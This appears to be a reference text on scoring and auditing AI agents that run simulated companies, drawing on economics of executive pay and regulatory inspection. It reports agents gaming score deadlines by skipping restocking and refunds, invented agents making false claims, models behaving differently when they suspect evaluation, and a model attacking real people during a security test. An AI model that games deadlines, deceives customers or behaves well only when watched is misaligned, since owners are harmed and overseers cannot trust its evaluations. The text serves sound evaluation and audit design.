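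They prefer gradual vesting to clawbacks because it prevents undeserved payments without requiring the board to act later. That seems right in theory, but the evidence is thin. They cite an estimate that top managers took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. The estimate shows how much money managers can take out before the damage appears, but not that slower vesting would have changed anyone's decisions. Companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks managed their earnings less through accruals and more through real spending.

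### What carries over to AI agents

The arithmetic of linear rewards applies to any agent that adds up its rewards, but the part about risk mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, because standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return. Nobody has to compensate the agent for a noisy score, although noise does slow learning.

However, people often use AI scores in nonlinear ways. A benchmark may have a pass mark, and a leaderboard may show only ranks or each model's best run. A developer who wants first place then has the same reason to gamble as a fund manager near the top of the rankings, even if the underlying score is a plain sum of dollars.

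Deferred pay has no direct counterpart for a model, which has no salary to wait for. The nearest equivalent is a delayed training reward. Suppose trainers record what an agent does over 365 days and calculate its reward from the balance on day 395. The training update would be the same if they had somehow known that balance on day 365, so the delay matters only because it lets them observe a terminal value instead of estimating it. The agent's savings and retirement no longer matter, but the measurement must still continue until the slowest damage appears.

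If a company is scored some time after its agent stops, someone has to run it in the meantime. In the simulation by Yan and colleagues, prices, budgets and reorder targets stay in force until an agent changes them, so an evaluator could run the market for another 60 days on each agent's last settings. Over those days, the GPT-6 Astra company that had stopped restocking would have had almost nothing to sell and at least $24,000 in fixed overhead to pay, which is more than a third of its official score. An agent that knew about the extra 60 days would have a good reason to leave the company in working order.

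This would partly test how well the settings work unattended, which isn't quite the same as running a company well. It would also only move the horizon, so a research project that takes 150 days would still earn no credit.

For software, the later result could be the number of tests that pass after a different agent has added the next feature. A leaderboard could publish a provisional score and replace it when that result arrives, or remove an entry if someone finds that the agent cheated. These changes would influence the developers, who decide what to train and release, but would influence the agent only if the developers used the later score in its training.

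### Noise, cost and different end dates

Scores vary widely between runs even when the end date is fixed. Yan and colleagues ran one of their simulated worlds three times with the same settings. GPT-5.6 Sol's average over eight line-ups of competitors was about $87,000, then $17,000, then $67,000. Qwen 3.8 Max went from a loss of $20,000 to a gain of $26,000 to a loss of $52,000.

Random stopping would make scores depend much more on luck. With a 0.2% chance of stopping each day, a run lasts 500 days on average, but one in ten would end within about 53 days and one in twenty would last more than about 1,500. If a company earned the same amount every day, so that only the length varied, the average of three runs, the number Chen and colleagues used, would typically be off by 58%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 100 runs. Yan and colleagues recorded roughly 20 million tokens per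 company, so 100 runs at that rate would use about 2 billion tokens for each model.

Different end dates also make agents hard to compare. An evaluator who stopped Claude Fable 5's best run on day 30, when the company had spent over a third of its starting cash, would have recorded a failure.

One remedy is to give every agent the same secret end dates. Chen and colleagues already use separate random-number streams for different parts of their simulation, so that agents given the same seed discover new customer groups in the same order through market research, whatever else they do. Another stream could set the end date. The evaluator would need new dates for each round of testing, since developers could learn the old ones from published runs.

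Discounting cash flows directly may be a better remedy than ending runs at random. The two methods are equivalent only on average, as Ribera Borrell and colleagues note, but an evaluator wants the average. Every agent would run for the same long period, and the cash flow *k* days after the start would have weight (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a formula for how long the period has to be. Covering 99% of the total weight takes 459 days if *p* is 1%, and about 2,300 days if *p* is 0.2%. The shorter period is a poor test of long-term planning because half the weight falls on the first 69 days. The drawback of the longer one is its length, which is more than four times that of today's 500-day simulations. In both, an agent would still wind down near the end, but this would affect very little of the score.

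Random stopping suits AI agents better than executives in one respect. Holmström points out that extra randomness in pay is normally wasteful, because a risk-averse employee wants compensation for it. An agent that maximises its average score needs no such compensation, though the randomness means the evaluator has to pay for more runs.

Comparisons can also be unfair if agents choose when to stop, so Luo and colleagues tested a fixed number of steps as well. Taking notes and running Python code didn't count as steps, so the step count didn't fully measure the agents' work.

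The other schedules require fewer resources. A simulator that already records daily balances can average them with almost no extra computation. Estimating a terminal value also takes little computation, but it requires a good deal of judgement. Deferral requires simulating extra days or, for a real business, waiting for them to pass.

### The six schedules side by side

The table shows how each schedule scores the two decisions. The dollar figures for the average are on a different scale from the rest, because steady earnings raise the average balance only about half as much as the final one. The terminal value includes $296 for the repair and subtracts debts. The figures for deferral assume the manager has left.

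| Schedule | $300 repair on day 360 | $1,000 bill paid a day late | Gaming it resists | Gaming it invites | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final snapshot | −$200 | +$1,000 | Tricks that reverse before the date | Inflating the last day, skipping maintenance | Strong evidence that people game it, from funds and banks at quarter-ends |
| Average of daily balances | −$4.11 | +$2.74 | Brief changes to the balance | Lasting inflation, discounts for early payment | Good but narrow: British banks at month-ends |
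| Random stopping, 1% a day | +$1,680 | −$9.80 | Winding down, costly tricks of timing | Cheap inflation kept up all the time, constant impatience | Good for people in repeated games, mixed for language models |
| Terminal value | +$96 | $0 | Running down assets, hiding debts | Inflated valuations, neglect of whatever has no listed value | Simulated robots; for companies, only the rescoring by Yan and colleagues |
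| Monthly scores, added up | −$200 | +$1,000 | Moving results between months | The same tricks on the last date, and at every month-end if there are targets | Mixed: studies of how often companies report |
| Deferral by 30 days, with clawback | +$400 | −$20 | Gains that reverse within 30 days | Damage that stays hidden for longer | Mostly theory, from Edmans and colleagues; weak evidence on clawbacks |

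## Audits that can detect gaming before a deadline

No scoring schedule prevents all gaming, so an owner may also want to check what the manager did. An auditor can look at whether activity bunches before the scoring date, whether gains reverse after it, whether late work is worse than earlier work, and whether the behaviour shifts when the date changes. Each pattern can also have an innocent explanation, though that explanation can differ from one pattern to another.

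### Activity that bunches before the date

Someone who games a scoring date usually has to act shortly before it, so the records should show an unusual rise or drop in some activity around then. GPT-6 Astra, for example, stopped restocking ten days before the end. Such a change suggests a response to the date, but not necessarily a harmful one, since people also work harder before deadlines.

An auditor needs something to compare the bunching with. *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) studied how schools disciplined students around the time of standardised tests. A school can raise its average by keeping weak students away on test day. If ten students would average 70 and the school suspends one who would have scored 40, the other nine average 73.3.

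Figlio compared the punishments two students received for the same incident, using 41,803 incidents in which both were suspended. Schools punished low-performing students more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades that took the tests. If the gap had grown because everyone was more tired and short-tempered at that time of year, it should have grown in the other grades too.

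### Gains that reverse afterwards

A reversal test checks whether a gain made just before the scoring date disappears just after it, as fund returns did on the first trading day of a new quarter. One way to measure this is

reversal = loss after the date / gain before the date

For the workshop's late bill, the reversal is $1,020 / $1,000, or 102%. Anything above 100% means that the owner ended up worse off.

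Whether an audit detects gaming depends on how long the auditor waits after the scoring date. A manager who skips the $300 repair on day 360 has $200 more cash on day 365, then loses $20 a day. This reversal equals 10% of the gain after one day, 100% after ten days and 300% after thirty. An auditor who used the one-day window from the fund studies would see almost nothing wrong. The harm from cancelled research might take years to show up, and refusing a refund costs the business nothing later if the customer was never coming back.

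Some gains reverse by chance, because an unusually good day tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. An auditor should therefore also measure how much gains reverse after dates that aren't scored.

### Late work that is worse

Many organisations lose any budget left over at the end of the financial year. The people spending it therefore have a reason to use it up before then, which is the opposite of the incentive for a manager scored on cash. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that the US federal government's spending on purchases in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week therefore accounted for almost 9% of the year's spending on purchases.

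Liebman and Mahoney found that year-end information technology projects had substantially lower quality ratings. They looked at quality as well because the rush to spend could be harmless. A sensible agency might keep some money back for emergencies and buy useful things with it once the year is nearly over.

That makes waste a much more likely explanation, though lower ratings alone don't show whether agencies chose worse projects or planned good ones too hastily. Late projects might also be more difficult, so an auditor should compare projects of similar type and size. Liebman and Mahoney also analysed the gains from letting agencies carry unspent money into the next year, which would in effect give the money a terminal value.

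Reviewers could grade a software agent's early and late code without knowing which was which. The tasks would have to be equally hard, because otherwise worse late code might only mean that the agent had left the difficult parts until last.

### Moving the date

The best way to find out whether a deadline causes a behaviour is to change only the deadline. If an agent stops restocking on day 490 of a 500-day task and on day 590 of a 600-day task, the deadline is the likely reason. If it stops on day 490 in both tasks, the cause is probably something else.

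Researchers usually can't change a company's financial year-end, so Oyer compared manufacturers whose financial years end at different times. An evaluator of AI agents can rerun the task with a different scoring date.

Moving the date still can't show that the behaviour was harmful. An agent that sensibly winds down a company before it closes will also wind it down later if the company closes later. To measure harm, the auditor has to keep the company running past the planned closing date and see what happens.

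### Whether to say what will be checked

Auditors can't check everything, so they have to decide whether to announce what they will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this to deterring drivers from speeding. Suppose the police can watch one mile of a ten-mile road, and speeding is worth $10 a mile to a driver.

| | Fine of $50 | Fine of $200 |
|---|---|---|
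| Drivers know which mile the police are watching | They obey on 1 mile | They obey on 1 mile |
| Drivers don't know | They obey nowhere | They obey on all 10 miles |

If the police keep the location secret, each mile carries a one in ten chance of a fine. The expected cost is $5 a mile with the smaller fine, which is too little to deter anyone, and $20 with the larger one. Secrecy therefore works much better than announcing the location when the fine is large, but worse when it is small.

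Lazear applies this to exams. Students who find learning very hard may not study at all if the exam could cover anything, so it's better to tell them exactly what it will cover. They may learn only that material, but otherwise they might learn nothing.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that short periods of heavy policing at random times can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. If a thin patrol deters nobody, a strong patrol on some days may work better than a thin one every day.

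The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who can check only one of an agent's ten duties. If a bad result would lower the agent's score a lot, the evaluator should keep secret which duty it will check. If the penalty is small compared with what the agent gains by neglecting a duty, it's better to announce that the check will cover the most important duty.

### Mixing scheduled and random inspections

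If a firm knows when it will be inspected, it can work hard just before the inspection and relax just after it. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out the best timing for a regulator whose inspections affect a firm's reputation.

In their model, the firm's quality is either high or low. Chance redraws it λ times a year on average, and effort makes a high draw more likely. Effort today therefore pays off only if its effect lasts until an inspection. The firm keeps working if, at every moment,

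E[e^(−(*r* + λ)τ)] ≥ *q*, where *q* = *k*(*r* + λ) / λ

Here τ is the time until the next inspection, E is the average over its possible values, *r* is the firm's impatience and *k* is the cost of effort. Inspections far in the future count for less, and inspections must be more frequent when effort costs more.

Suppose λ is 0.9 a year, *r* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.54, so *q* is 0.6. The table shows three policies that are just enough to keep the firm working.

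| Policy | When the regulator inspects | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Every 186 days | 186 days |
| Random | At any time, with a constant chance | 243 days |
| Mixed | Never in the first 91 days, with a 43% chance on day 91, then at random | 231 days |

Random inspections cost the least because they keep the firm's incentive constant. A scheduled inspection must come soon enough to motivate the firm on the day after the previous one, so the incentive becomes stronger than necessary as the next inspection approaches.

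Some random inspections come too soon after the last one, when quality has probably not changed and the regulator learns little. The mixed policy avoids these by leaving each firm alone for a fixed time after an inspection. A regulator with many firms can then inspect a share of them when that time is up and choose among the rest at random.

Random inspections are best if the regulator mainly needs to motivate the firm. Scheduled inspections are best if the regulator mainly needs information and the firm has its own reasons to maintain quality. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of the first case and aircraft safety as an example of the second. They assume that the regulator can commit to an inspection policy and that the firm cares more about its reputation than about fines.

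Whether inspections should be predictable also depends on the kind of work. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball (2023) considers a worker on a long project who loses the job if an inspection reveals shirking. Regular inspections are best if the work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. That would favour scheduled reviews of research and surprise checks on maintenance.

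Scheduled inspections are also best in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), where the agent can report its own lapses. The inspector pauses regular inspections while the agent is reporting a problem.

The arguments about incentives apply to an AI agent only if the inspection's result affects its score or training. Otherwise, the inspection only provides information.

### Matched copies with different deadlines

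This audit, for an agent that runs a simulated company and is scored on the company's cash on day 365, is this reference's own proposal. It combines a moved scoring date with a reversal test.

The evaluator runs the company to day 330 without mentioning an end date, saves everything, including the agent's history, and makes 60 copies. Each copy then gets one of three messages, with 20 copies per message:

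- The task ends on day 365.
- The task has a 1 in 150 chance of ending each night.
- The task continues to day 500.

On day 350, the second and third messages imply about the same expected time left. About a fifth of the random-end copies would draw an end date before day 365, but the evaluator lets them continue without telling the agent, so that all 60 can be compared.

From day 350 to day 365, the evaluator records how much each agent spends on stock and maintenance, how many valid refund requests it pays, and how many of its claims to customers, suppliers and the owner are false according to the simulator's records. On day 366, the evaluator replaces every agent with the same fixed set of rules and runs the companies for another 60 days. Apart from chance, any later differences between the groups come from the state in which the agents left their companies.

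The averages below are invented.

| | Told it ends on day 365 | Told it ends at random | Told it continues to day 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on stock | $400 | $2,900 | $3,000 |
| Spending on maintenance | $100 | $580 | $600 |
| Refunds paid, out of 20 valid requests for $5 | 6 | 17 | 18 |
| False claims | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cash on day 365 | $28,160 | $25,125 | $25,000 |
| Cash on day 425 | $34,500 | $36,950 | $37,000 |

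The agents with a known deadline finished day 365 with $3,160 more than those told to expect scoring on day 500. They had spent $2,600 less on stock, $500 less on maintenance and $60 less on refunds. Sixty days later, their companies were $2,500 behind the other group's.

Of the $5,660 total swing, $2,600 is for stock that the agents hadn't bought and that had to be bought under the rules. This only moves a cost from before the scoring date to after it. The owner's real loss is $2,500, from empty shelves, breakdowns and lost customers.

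However, the agents made three false claims on average whatever they expected, so the deadline doesn't explain them. The claims are still misconduct. An auditor who looked only at the group that knew the deadline might have blamed the year-end deadline for them.

### Telling an honest wind-down from gaming

These invented results alone wouldn't show that the agents were gaming the score, because the first group had reason to believe the company was about to close.

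To find out, the evaluator needs a fourth group of agents, told that cash on day 365 decides the score but the owner will keep the company open afterwards. If these agents also run down the stock and skip repairs, they are raising the score at the owner's expense. If they behave like the agents told to expect day 500, the wind-down in the first group was probably an honest response to a real ending. The refused refunds would still need explaining, because the customers' requests were valid whether or not the company was about to close.

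### Too few runs

Three runs per group would not be enough. If cash on day 425 has a standard deviation of $4,000 across runs, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of about $3,300, which is larger than the $2,500 difference the evaluator wants to detect. With 20 runs per group, the standard error falls to about $1,300.

Starting runs from a saved company reduces token use. At the rate Yan and colleagues recorded, 60 runs from day 330 to day 365 would use about 84 million tokens, compared with almost 900 million if each began on day 1. But copies made on day 330 can't show whether an agent would have cancelled a long research project on day 200 because of the deadline. Testing that requires some full runs in which the agent knows the date from the beginning.

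Evaluators may not have time for many full runs. Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs have risen sharply and that some testers get far less time with new models before release.

### Audits that move the gaming elsewhere

An agent that knows the auditor will check stock, maintenance and refunds can save money on something else, such as product quality. Companies did something similar when they increased real earnings management after accounting rules became stricter. Cash on day 425 is harder to game because it reflects any harm that has reached the accounts by then, whatever the agent cut. It still misses damage that reaches the accounts later and harm to customers that never costs the company money.

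The evaluator could also vary the number of extra days and keep it secret. If it were always 60, developers could train agents to set the company up to do well for only those 60 days.

### Models that suspect a test

An agent may behave better when it suspects an audit, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test covered by the report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

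A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

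This makes a clean result from the matched copies harder to interpret than a bad one. If every agent suspects a test and keeps the shelves full to be safe, the groups will look alike even if the agents would behave differently in a real business. If one group does cut refunds, suspecting a test is not a good excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during a security test. In reruns, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
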